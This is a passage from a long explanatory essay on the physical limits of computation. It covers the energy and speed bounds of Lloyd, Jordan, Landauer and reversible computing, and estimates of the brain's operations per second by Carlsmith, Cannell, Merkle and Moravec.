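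Errors are another obstacle. A computer that corrects its errors has to get rid of the information about them, and Lloyd assumed that the laptop would radiate it at the temperature of its memory. Its surface could then release roughly 10^41 bits per second. At more than 10^50 operations per second, the laptop could tolerate no more than about one error in ten billion operations. It would also give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun, and without a continuous supply of energy it would radiate the equivalent of its whole mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

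Keeping the error records inside the computer only delays the problem. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, point out that every round of error correction uses up blank bits. A computation needs blank bits in proportion to its length, however low the error rate.

Lloyd gave a much lower figure for matter that stays in the form of atoms. A kilogram contains about 10^25 nuclei, each of which could store one bit. The electric and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. This is about fifty billion times less than the ultimate laptop, but it doesn't require an explosion. Getting data in and out would still be hard. At 10^12 bits per second, a computer with only 10^23 bits would take thousands of years to read through its memory once.

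The way a computer controls its gates can lower the rate further. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, imagined a puck sliding along a track and triggering one gate each time it moves by its own length. Doubling the rate means doubling the puck's speed, which takes four times the energy. Woods proved that the same limit applies to every computer with classical control that performs gates one after another in a fixed running time, so the rate grows only with the square root of the power. A control system in a suitable quantum state, with more precise timing but less certain energy, could make the rate grow almost in proportion to the power, even if the data remained classical.

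### Gravity and serial machines

Shrinking the ultimate laptop would let its parts communicate faster. Its smallest possible size is that of a one-kilogram black hole, which has a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. Lloyd calculated that at this size it would still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, since its energy would be the same, but its memory would fall to about 4 × 10^16 bits. A signal could travel around the black hole in about the time a bit takes to flip.

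It is unclear whether anyone could use such a computer, even in principle. A black hole of this mass would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. The answer would have to be read from its radiation, which many physicists now think carries information about what fell in. Reilly and Lloyd are pessimistic because the hole would perform about 10^16 operations for every bit it can store, so even an error rate of one in 10^16 would fill its memory with error records. They add that decoding the radiation may be an extremely hard computation.

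The black-hole size also sets Gorelik's ceiling of about 10^43 steps per second for a serial processor, described above. By quantum theory, each step in a processor of mass M takes at least h/Mc², and a signal takes at least about GM/c³ to cross the processor, where G is the gravitational constant. Both times equal √(Gh/c⁵), or about 10^-43 seconds, at a mass of about 55 micrograms. A heavier or lighter processor would be slower.

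The total speed of Lloyd's machines exceeds Gorelik's ceiling of 10^43 operations per second because so many bits flip at once. Each bit stays well below that ceiling, flipping about 10^19 times per second in the one-litre laptop and about 10^34 times per second in the one-kilogram black hole.

### Jordan's counterexample

The Margolus-Levitin theorem limits how often a system can reach a new distinguishable state. To turn this into a limit on computing, Lloyd and many others assumed that each logical operation produces such a state. The assumption holds for ordinary digital computers, since a flipped bit is always distinguishable from an unflipped one. Jordan showed that a quantum computer can work without reaching a new distinguishable state at every operation.

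His design is based on one by the physicist Richard Feynman. It has a row of clock qubits alongside the qubits that hold the data. Exactly one clock qubit is on at a time, and the position of this marker records how many gates the computer has performed. The qubits interact so that moving the marker forward one place applies the next gate to the data, and moving it back one place undoes the most recent gate. The marker travels along the row like a free particle along a line, and the computation proceeds without outside control.

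A quantum particle does not need to have a definite position. Jordan started the marker in a broad wave packet, spread over about as many places as there are gates in the whole computation, G. When a train with a hundred carriages moves forward by one carriage, it still covers almost the same stretch of track, and it occupies an entirely new stretch only after moving its full length. In the same way, the wave packet reaches a state distinguishable from its starting state only after moving its own width, and by then the computer has performed about G gates.

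A marker spread over the first G places would normally mean that some gates had already been performed at the start. Jordan avoided this by adding idle steps, which do nothing to the data, at both ends of the row. The packet begins entirely among the first idle steps, crosses the real gates and finishes among the last idle steps. It passes through about three distinguishable states, whether G is a thousand or a billion. The packet spreads somewhat as it travels, so Jordan worked out an example with 2G idle steps at each end. A measurement at the end gives the finished result with a probability of at least 88%.

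The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the computation still works because the timings are all linked and the gates always act in the right order.

In this design, the average energy above the ground state and the energy spread both fall in proportion to 1/G², where G is the number of gates, while the number of gates per second falls only in proportion to 1/G. With a thousand times as many gates, the computer would run a thousand times more slowly but need a millionth of the energy, so the number of gates per second for each joule would be a thousand times higher, and this ratio can grow without limit. A second version keeps the gate rate constant while the energy spread shrinks, but its average energy is not close to the ground state. Both versions need forces among only four qubits at a time, and Jordan showed how to lay out the qubits on a flat surface so that these forces act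 only over short distances.

*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a smaller example of the same loophole. It describes a problem that one qubit can solve faster than the limit allows for classical hardware, by using states that are not fully distinguishable.

### Assumptions that restore a limit

Jordan thought it unlikely that computers could be infinitely fast in the real universe, and looked for further physical assumptions that would rule this out.

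A cap on the strength of the forces between qubits is one constraint that might be enough to restore a speed limit. In Jordan's designs, gates per second per joule can grow without limit, but making the gates themselves faster at a fixed energy requires stronger forces as G increases. Jordan left open whether such a cap would suffice, and whether a computer of this kind could cope with noise and imperfect parts.

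Limits on how tightly qubits can be packed and how fast signals can travel are more clearly sufficient to bound computing speed. A gate acting on two neighbouring qubits takes at least as long as a signal takes to travel between them. Suppose a one-litre, one-kilogram computer has 10^25 atoms and stores one qubit in each. The atoms are about 5 × 10^-10 metres apart, a distance light covers in about 1.5 × 10^-18 seconds. If all the atoms work in pairs, the computer can perform at most about 3 × 10^42 gates per second, whatever its energy. This is a few hundred times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter but far below 10^50, so Jordan's loophole makes little difference to a computer made of atoms. Analysing much denser matter would require a theory of quantum gravity, and Jordan doubted that such a simple calculation would still be valid.

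Counting energy differently brings back a limit for quantum search. Grover's algorithm finds one correct answer among 2^n possibilities on a quantum computer in about 2^(n/2) steps, the square root of the number needed by trial and error. The number of steps in Bremermann's searches with 309 on-off inputs would therefore be enough for about twice as many inputs. The algorithm starts with all the possible answers in superposition and gradually shifts the weight to the correct one. Riedinger (2026) notes in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* that one form of this search reaches a new distinguishable state only once, when it arrives at the answer. The minimum energy set by the Margolus-Levitin theorem is then almost zero, however many possibilities there are.

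Riedinger considered the work that a power source has to supply. A battery or a barrel of oil holds a nearly definite amount of energy. To put a computer into a superposition of energies, it must be able to supply the highest energy in that superposition, even if the average is much lower. From this he derived the least work W needed to find the answer with probability P in time t:

W ≥ (ħ/t) √(2^n P − 1)

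He also designed a search procedure that very nearly reaches this limit, so no one can improve on it substantially. For a given time and probability, every two extra bits double the work required. Even so, the limit would allow a quantum computer with the 65-megawatt power supply of a large data centre to find a 256-bit key in under a tenth of a second, if anyone could build one that efficient. The limit applies to a self-contained computer that can recognise the right answer, and Riedinger left extending it to other algorithms for future work.

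## Limits set by heat at a given power

The speed limits in the last section depend on how much energy a computer contains. The speed of a brain or a data centre also depends on how fast it receives energy, because it has to replace any energy that computation turns into heat.

Frank (2002), in *The Physical Limits of Computing*, considered a device that stores a bit in one electron, held one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules) above its lowest energy. The Margolus-Levitin theorem limits it to about 10^15 switches per second. If the device keeps its energy from one switch to the next, it needs no power. If it turns the whole electronvolt into heat each time, it uses 0.16 milliwatts. Twenty watts could then run only about 125,000 such devices, making about 10^20 switches per second in total. The maximum number of steps per second at a given power therefore depends on the minimum heat each step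 must release.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Frank derived this minimum from the fact that the basic laws of physics are reversible. Two different states of a closed system never turn into the same state, so the present state always contains enough information to work out the past. Erasing a bit leaves it at 0 whether it was a 0 or a 1, so the information about which it was must move somewhere else, such as into the random motion of nearby atoms.

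If the surroundings can be in any of W states, then together with a bit that may be 0 or 1 they have 2W possible states before the bit is erased. All of these must remain distinct afterwards, and the bit now has only one state, so the surroundings must have 2W. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of states, so the entropy of the surroundings rises by k ln 2W − k ln W, which is k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat, which is the Landauer limit.

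At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a power of 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Cold air around the head does not lower the minimum energy per erasure, because the brain has to pass its heat to the blood and skull, as the physicist Jess Riedel pointed out to Carlsmith. Bremermann's limit for a 1.4-kilogram brain is about 28 orders of magnitude higher than this maximum erasure rate.

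Jeongmin Hong and colleagues tested the Landauer limit in 2016 on tiny magnets that each store one bit. With a laser probe, they measured an energy loss of about 4.2 × 10^-21 joules when a magnet switched at 300 kelvin, which is 44% above the limit at that temperature. Experiments in 2012 and 2014 with microscopic particles held in traps had also agreed with the theory.

Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reported on a superconducting memory bit that takes an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip. It works at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C), where that minimum is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. Refrigeration cancels this advantage, because even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to 300 kelvin. The minimum for the whole system is therefore the same as at room temperature.

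### Reversible computing

A computer that never erased anything could in principle release arbitrarily little heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how such a machine could still do useful calculations. It keeps enough information at each step to undo that step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. The backward run clears the intermediate results by undoing the steps that produced them, leaving only the original input and the answer.

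Running the calculation backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and the machine has to store all the intermediate results until it does so, which can take a lot of memory in a long calculation. Bennett later found a way to save memory by undoing the calculation in sections, though this means repeating some steps. Carlsmith's understanding, after talking to several experts, was that the overheads are manageable, something like a small multiple of the running time and circuit size.

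Speed is a bigger problem for adiabatic chips. An ordinary chip charges a wire to represent a 1 and later drains it, losing the stored energy as heat. An adiabatic chip changes the voltage gradually and returns much of the energy to its power supply. The slower the change, the less heat the wire's resistance produces. Hannah Earley, the chief technology officer of the London start-up Vaire, told the science website FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. The chip then performs half as many steps per second and loses half as much energy on each. Two slowed chips can therefore do the work of one fast chip with half the power, but the second chip adds to the cost. Slowing down also helps only up to a point, because transistors leak a little current even when they are switched off.

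Errors also increase the energy needed, because running the calculation backwards doesn't clear the records of them. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that a reversible computer also has to work whatever state a stray component is in, while an ordinary one can use energy to force the component into the right state.

Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that reversible computing can avoid the Landauer limit. He told Open Philanthropy that reusing the machine requires erasing the old input and everything stored along the way, and that this cancels the energy savings. Running the calculation backward, as Bennett proposed, seems to clear the intermediate results without erasing them. Wolpert is right that the old input has to be erased, but the number of erasures depends on the size of the input and output, not on the length of the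 calculation. A calculation with a million bits of input and output and a trillion steps would need about a million erasures instead of a trillion.

Working hardware exists but is at an early stage. Frank's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built several almost fully adiabatic processors in the late 1990s, and he later joined the company Vaire. Kahn (2025) reported in May that Vaire's first component tests suggested it could halve the electricity used for many computations. In August 2025, Vaire tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder at 500 million cycles per second. If this is the ratio of ordinary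 to actual energy use, the saving is 29%, consistent with the Science News figure.

Vaire deliberately kept the logic on its first chip simple. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had put more effort into the resonator, which recycles the energy, and that a second chip would concentrate on logic. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes the early silicon as a proof of concept, not a commercial product. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* called the component promising but said more demonstrators had to follow.

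A 30% saving is small compared with the room for improvement. Carlsmith calculated that the V100 graphics processor uses about a billion times kT ln 2 per FLOP. He estimated that digital computers in 2020 used 10^5 to 10^6 times the limit for each bit erased, and he expected progress in conventional designs to level off between 10^3 and 10^5 times the limit.

### An upper bound for the brain

Carlsmith used the Landauer limit to look for an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. He started from the 7 × 10^21 erasures per second that 20 watts allow. That number is generous, since loose estimates suggest that about 40% of the brain's energy goes to tasks other than signalling, such as upkeep.

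The maximum number of FLOPs per second depends on how many bits each FLOP erases. A computer that combines two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result loses at least 8 bits, so the budget allows at most about 9 × 10^20 such operations per second. Real circuits also erase intermediate bits. The most efficient multiplier in a comparison that Carlsmith cites erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 multiplications per second.

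These figures would answer the question if the brain worked in FLOPs. Carlsmith explained the difficulty by adding mortar to his comparison of bricks and steel. Suppose each brick needs a pound of mortar, and an old bridge took 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one, but if it is steel, the amount of mortar is a poor guide to how many bricks would replace it. A brain might likewise do a lot of useful computing for each bit it erases. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number takes many FLOPs but need not erase anything, because multiplying the factors gives back the original number.

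The bound therefore also requires that each useful operation in the brain dissipate at least kT ln 2, and that one FLOP be enough to reproduce what that operation achieves. Riedel and another physicist, Jared Kaplan, thought that something like this was true. Kaplan argued that computing systems rarely do much with a bit before erasing it. Riedel gave the example of someone dodging a rock, whose brain has to reduce the light from trillions of photons to a choice between left and right, and discards nearly everything else. Christiano was less sure that erasing is the natural way to compute. He argued that if evolution had access to useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start.

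Carlsmith found the evidence from the brain's hardware more convincing. Its parts are large and warm, have to boost their signals above the noise, and rely on diffusion, which itself increases entropy. These features make reversible operation unlikely, although Frank told him that some processes in the brain might come close to it. The brain's energy use is also evidence against reversible operation, since a single spike dissipates at least 10^10 kT. Even one molecule of ATP, the brain's chemical fuel, releases about 25 kT, so 20 watts corresponds to at most 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful work as one FLOP, which gives a maximum of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

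Carlsmith concluded that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and gave an under 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He acknowledged that the hardware arguments hardly use Landauer's principle. They compare a FLOP directly with an amount of energy, and kT ln 2 has no special importance in that comparison.

Wolpert accepted the figure for erasures as a first rough estimate but thought that a rigorous one would take a large research project. Landauer's original formula assumes that a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that the computer gives its heat to surroundings at one temperature. In the modern, generalised version, the minimum heat depends on how far entropy falls. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so resetting it can release less than half as much heat. Bits in the brain are also correlated, so counting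 them one by one can overstate the minimum. The brain also continually takes in new information and performs many computations at once, whereas the principle concerns the drop in entropy at each step of a calculation.

These complications could move the ceiling in either direction, but Wolpert expected the brain's actual rate to be far below it, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. He did not think biology is always so wasteful. He recalled from a study he co-wrote that ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, use only about a hundred times the theoretical minimum energy. The study itself, as Carlsmith quotes it, puts the gap at about a factor of ten.

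### Whether the brain is close to its limit

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, argues that the brain is much closer to its thermodynamic limit than these comparisons suggest. He was disputing the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain falls about six orders of magnitude short of it. Both wanted to know how far AI hardware could surpass the brain's efficiency.

Heat can flip a stored bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy holding the bit in place. At 0.1 electronvolts, the error rate is around 1%. Cannell therefore uses about one electronvolt for a reliable bit, which is some 50 times kT ln 2.

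He assumes that synapses multiply signals in analog form by letting through a varying number of charged particles. A flow of N particles fluctuates randomly by about √N, so it can represent about √N distinct levels. Representing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication uses about 10^-15 joules, and the 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second that he attributes to the brain need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

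He then adds the power used by the wiring. The brain has about a billion metres of axons and dendrites, and he assumes they carry ten bits per second on average. If a reliable signal loses one electronvolt for every nanometre it travels, the wiring uses another watt or so. Cannell gives the brain a power budget of 10 watts, so by this estimate it uses only about ten times the minimum.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post written in response, disputes all three energy requirements. On reliability, it argues that some of the energy holding a bit in place can be recovered, so only kT ln 2 has to become heat.

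A simple model shows how this works. A particle sits in one of two hollows, the left one standing for 0 and the right one for 1. To erase the bit, an experimenter removes the barrier between the hollows and slowly raises the floor of the right one. This takes work only when the particle is there, and when the floor has reached a height E the probability of that is 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)). Adding up the work over the whole rise gives

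∫₀^∞ dE / (1 + e^(E/kT)) = kT ln 2

Once the floor has risen by 40 kT, the chance that the particle is still on the wrong side is about 4 × 10^-18, and the total work is still no more than kT ln 2. The experimenter then restores the barrier and lowers the empty hollow without doing any work. Raising the floor by 40 kT in one jump takes far more work, 20 kT on average, because the particle is on the right-hand side half the time.

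Highly reliable erasure therefore does not require much heat if it is slow enough. The follow-up post *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* came to the same conclusion. Cannell correctly objected that reaching kT ln 2 exactly would take almost unlimited time, but Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and John Bechhoefer showed in 2020 that the extra energy required is inversely proportional to the time allowed, so a machine can come close to that limit in a finite time.

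The energy dissipated by erasure also depends on the order of the steps. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) considers controls whose sequence of settings is the same forwards and backwards. With these controls, erasure dissipates far more energy than the Landauer limit, and the amount grows without bound as the error rate approaches zero. The slow erasure above avoids this because its steps come in a different order when reversed. Cannell's figure is thus reasonable for a machine that switches quickly and discards its signal energy, but thermodynamics doesn't require it.

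The response also denies that multiplication has to be analog. It puts the minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally at 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's synapse. This minimum assumes that the circuit erases only the sixteen input bits. With the 512 erasures of the multiplier that Carlsmith cites, it would be about 9 electronvolts, still some 650 times below Cannell's figure. Cannell answers that a digital multiplier needs about 10,000 transistors. If each transistor dissipated an electronvolt, the multiplier would use more energy than the synapse, but this again assumes that reliable switches must dissipate their energy.

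Cannell's estimate is also very sensitive to the precision of a synapse. He cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Five bits require only about 1,000 particles, which would cut the energy by a factor of 64. He points out that the most precise synapses would account for most of the total, so the average may fall by less.

The energy used to send bits along wires is no more fundamental a limit. The response points out that moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving it, as with Landauer's floppy disks. Ordinary cables already use less than Cannell's figure of one electronvolt per bit per nanometre. A reader of his essay pointed out that 10-gigabit Ethernet uses two to five watts at each end of a 100-metre copper cable. Counting traffic in both directions, this is 2 to 5 × 10^-21 joules per bit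 per nanometre, or 30 to 80 times less than Cannell's figure. However, such a cable is far thicker than an axon, so the comparison does not show that a brain could save as much energy in the same space.

Cannell argues that a smaller brain would need less wiring but would overheat. He calculates that a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. His formula describes an object that loses heat only by radiation, whereas blood cools the brain and flowing air or liquid cools a chip. He says a modern graphics processor gives off nearly a million watts per square metre, which by the same formula would put it at about 2,000 kelvin, but real processors run at well under 400 kelvin.

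Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that a reversible computer could eventually be more efficient than the brain. He considered superconducting wires impractical and optical ones too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a chip. He also said that almost nobody was working on reversible computing. His calculation is best read as an estimate for hardware that discards its signal energy at every step. Even for such hardware, the result depends heavily on the assumed precision and wiring. Ice River already recovers some of that energy, but far too little to match the brain's efficiency.

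## Merkle's three estimates of the brain's operations per second

At the Landauer limit, 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. Merkle instead divided the brain's power by the energy a real nerve impulse uses, which gave an upper limit more than three million times lower. He compared this limit with two estimates that don't involve energy, one based on the number of synapses and one on the eye.

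Merkle was working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto when he posted the article to a nanotechnology newsgroup in June 1989. The newsletter *Foresight Update* printed it that August. Most of the inputs in this short article come from neuroscience textbooks. Merkle thought that neither of the usual measures of computer speed, millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and millions of FLOPs per second, suited the brain. He suggested counting synaptic operations or adding up the distances that all nerve impulses travel in a second. The distance measure came from chip design, where getting a signal from one gate to the next becomes a major problem as the gates get smaller and faster. A brain has the same problem, since it can't compute unless impulses carry information between synapses.

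### Counting synapses

Merkle assumed the brain has roughly 10^15 synapses, each receiving about 10 impulses per second, which gives 10^16 synaptic operations per second.

At the 20% release rate that Quanta Magazine gives, only about 2 × 10^15 of these affect the receiving cell. The multiplication also doesn't measure how much computing a synapse does each time, which could be more or less than one FLOP.

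### Scaling up the retina

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the few parts of the nervous system whose function researchers understand fairly well. Its output leaves through the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million axons that belong mostly to ganglion cells. A typical ganglion cell performs a center-surround computation, comparing the brightness at the center of a small patch of the image with the brightness around it. The two roughly cancel when the patch is evenly lit, but a bright spot or an edge produces a difference.

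A computer can do the same by adding the light readings from the centre and subtracting those from the surround. Merkle assumed that this takes about 100 additions and that the cell repeats it about 100 times per second. He credited both figures to a private communication from the computer-vision researcher Tom Binford. He called the additions "analog adds" because nerve cells combine continuously varying voltages. Each ganglion cell then performs the equivalent of 10,000 additions per second, and a million of them perform 10^10.

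Merkle scaled the estimate for the retina up to the whole brain by the number of nerve cells. The retina has about 10^8, and the range in his textbook for the whole brain was 10^10 to 10^12. The brain therefore has 100 to 10,000 times as many, which gives 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second.

That spread comes entirely from the neuron count, which researchers have since narrowed down. A brain with 86 billion neurons has 860 times as many as the retina, which gives 8.6 × 10^12 operations per second, or about 10^13. Even with Goriely's wider range of 61 to 99 billion neurons, the estimate stays between 6 × 10^12 and 10^13.

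It is much less certain that a neuron elsewhere in the brain does as much computing as one in the retina. Judging by Merkle's estimates, it might do more. He estimates that the retina performs 100 additions per second per nerve cell. If 10^11 neurons share the 10^16 synaptic operations per second he estimates for the brain, each accounts for 100,000 per second.

### Moravec's estimates

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already extrapolated from the retina to the whole brain in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and Merkle noted that their results agreed well. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls an earlier estimate from the early 1970s, when he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 per second. AI researchers' computers then performed about 10^6 operations per second, and his colleagues found the estimate horribly pessimistic.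 His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

Moravec used the retina because robot vision programs had begun to do similar work, which let him estimate how many computer instructions would match the work of nerve tissue. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998), a later article, gives his inputs most clearly. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections for each image and seems to process about ten images per second, so matching it takes 10^9 instructions per second. Merkle's 10^10 is higher only because he assumed 100 repetitions per second instead of ten.

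In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated 10^9 operations per second for the retina and scaled this up to 10^13 for the brain, treating the brain as 10,000 times larger. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes this as the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. Merkle also reaches 10^13, but he starts from a retina estimate ten times higher and treats the brain as 1,000 times larger. Moravec later said that he had scaled up by neuron count. With the modern count, that method would lower his figure to about 10^12.

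By the late 1990s he was scaling by volume, on the grounds that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, 100,000 times that of the retina, and his estimate rose to 10^14 instructions per second. But he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. That area is too small, because the retina lines most of the inside of an eyeball about 2.4 centimetres across and covers closer to ten square centimetres. With the larger area, the ratio falls to a few thousand and the estimate to a few times 10^12.

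Moravec offered chess as supporting evidence. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. This evidence is weak because Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction. If Deep Blue had been ten times slower, a fraction of one in three hundred would have sounded about as plausible.

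He also pointed out that his figure applies to very efficient programs. Divided among 10^11 neurons, 10^14 instructions per second is only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate it. The programs he had in mind would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without imitating each cell. Carlsmith's report calls this way of estimating the "functional method".

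The choice of function greatly affects the estimate. Moravec chose vision, which nervous systems do extremely well after hundreds of millions of years of evolution. He wrote in 1991 that an average computer was already a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic. In 1998 he rated human ability at general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction per second. A brain can therefore be rated at 10^14 instructions per second or at less than one, depending on whether the estimate is based on vision or arithmetic. Scaling up from the retina assumes that the rest of the brain uses its tissue about as well as the retina does.

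The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose attacked that assumption when he reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He thought too little was known about what the other parts of the brain do for the extrapolation to be convincing. He also disliked describing computers and animals as "equivalent", because a general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider's nervous system does could also do complicated scientific calculations that no spider needs, and so would be far superior to the spider. Moravec later conceded part of this, writing that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of a specialised one. Penrose's more basic objection was his belief that conscious thought involves something no computer can carry out, in which case no number of operations per second would be enough.

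### The energy of one jump

Merkle's energy estimate uses only the power available and the energy a spike uses to jump from one node of Ranvier to the next, so Merkle does not need to assume anything about what the brain is computing.

A neuron's membrane is a thin insulating layer with conducting fluid on each side, so it stores electric charge like a capacitor. The stored energy is ½CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance (the charge stored per volt, in farads).

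The membrane has a capacitance of about one microfarad per square centimetre. Merkle chose a fairly small node with a surface of 30 square microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), which gives 3 × 10^-13 farads. The myelin-covered stretch that follows is about 1,000 microns long, 500 times as long as the two-micron node. Myelin is a thick insulator that lowers the capacitance per square micron by a factor of about 250, so the covered stretch adds twice the capacitance of the node, for a total of 9 × 10^-13 farads.

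For the voltage, Merkle started with the 60 millivolts across the resting membrane. Sodium is more concentrated outside the cell than inside, and this difference pushes sodium inward about as strongly as another 50 millivolts would. He used the sum, 0.11 volts:

½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

Each passing spike discharges this capacitor, and the cell has to recharge it. Recharging takes more than a million times as much energy as the Landauer limit at body temperature.

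Merkle put the brain's total power at 25 watts and reduced the figure to 10, because a significant part doesn't go into useful computation. At 5 × 10^-15 joules per Ranvier operation, 10 watts allows 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Since each operation moves an impulse one millimetre, all the impulses in a brain could together travel two billion kilometres per second, about thirteen times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

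He regarded this as an upper bound because larger myelinated axons and axons without myelin use more energy, and he had left out several other sources of heat. It isn't a strict bound, though, because his figure of 10 watts is a guess and lowers the result. His node, two microns long with a surface of 30 square microns, would also be almost five microns across, and a thinner axon would need less energy for each jump.

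### From jumps to synaptic operations

To compare this figure with his synapse count, Merkle had to know how far a signal travels between synapses. Textbooks didn't usually give this distance, so he estimated it from the speed of human vision.

A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Crossing a synapse takes about one millisecond, so a signal can cross at most 100 synapses in sequence in that time. Merkle thought the signal probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. If it crosses 100 synapses over that distance, it crosses one per millimetre. One Ranvier operation then corresponds to one synaptic operation, and the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 of either per second.

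This is the weakest step in the article. One hundred synapses is the most that could fit into the time, and that leaves no time for the signal to travel along the axons. If the signal passed only ten synapses, there would be one synapse for every ten jumps, and the result would fall to 2 × 10^14.

A more serious problem, in the opposite direction, is that the calculation follows one signal along one route, although axons branch and a single spike can reach thousands of synapses. Cannell's figure of about a billion metres of axons and dendrites in the brain suggests a much closer spacing, with 100 to 1,000 synapses per millimetre if the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them. Correcting only the spacing would raise Merkle's ceiling to between 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, but this would be misleading because much of that wiring has no myelin, so his energy per millimetre doesn't apply to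 it.

Measuring the energy used at the synapse avoids the conversion. *Energetics of the brain and AI*, a later blog post, reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that puts the energy of each synaptic transmission at 10^-14 joules. Ten watts would then power 10^15 transmissions per second, which is close to Merkle's answer and doesn't depend on his guess about spacing.

### Measured and guessed inputs

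The table below shows how each estimate changes when only one input changes. The alternative figures for synapses and firing rates are the lowest that Carlsmith considers likely, and the lower repetition rate for the retina is Moravec's. The 2.6 watts is 13% of the brain's 20 watts, the share that *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives for spiking. The other alternatives, apart from the modern neuron count, are only illustrations.

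| Input | Merkle's value | Basis | Alternative | New result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^15 | rough count | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Impulses per synapse per second | 10 | rough average | 0.1 | 10^14 |
| Additions per retinal computation | 100 | expert's guess | 1,000 | 10^13 to 10^15 |
| Retinal computations per second | 100 | expert's guess | 10 | 10^11 to 10^13 |
| Neurons in the brain | 10^10 to 10^12 | textbook range | 8.6 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^12 |
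| Power for useful computation | 10 watts | measured total, guessed share | 2.6 watts | 5 × 10^14 |
| Voltage | 110 millivolts | measured | 60 millivolts | 6 × 10^15 |
| Width of the axon at a node | about 5 microns | chosen example | 1 micron | 10^16 |
| Synapses passed per millimetre | 1 | guess from speed of vision | 0.1 | 2 × 10^14 |

Well-measured inputs, such as the number of axons in the optic nerve (a million), the capacitance of the membrane and the brain's total power, add little uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty comes from the average firing rate, the work done by each retinal cell and the spacing of synapses. Errors can also add up. Using both of Carlsmith's lowest figures reduces the synapse-based estimate from 10^16 to 10^13 operations per second, which is Merkle's lower limit.

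### What the range covers

The upper end of Merkle's range, 10^16 operations per second, comes from his synapse count. The lower end, 10^13, is the middle of his retina estimate. That estimate started at 10^12, and he gave no reason for leaving out the lowest part. 10^12 operations per second was also the planned speed of the TF-1, a computer that IBM was then building and expected to have working in 1991. The modern neuron count happens to support Merkle's choice, since it puts his retina estimate at about 10^13, but the same count gives about 10^12 when combined with Moravec's lower estimate of the retina's speed.

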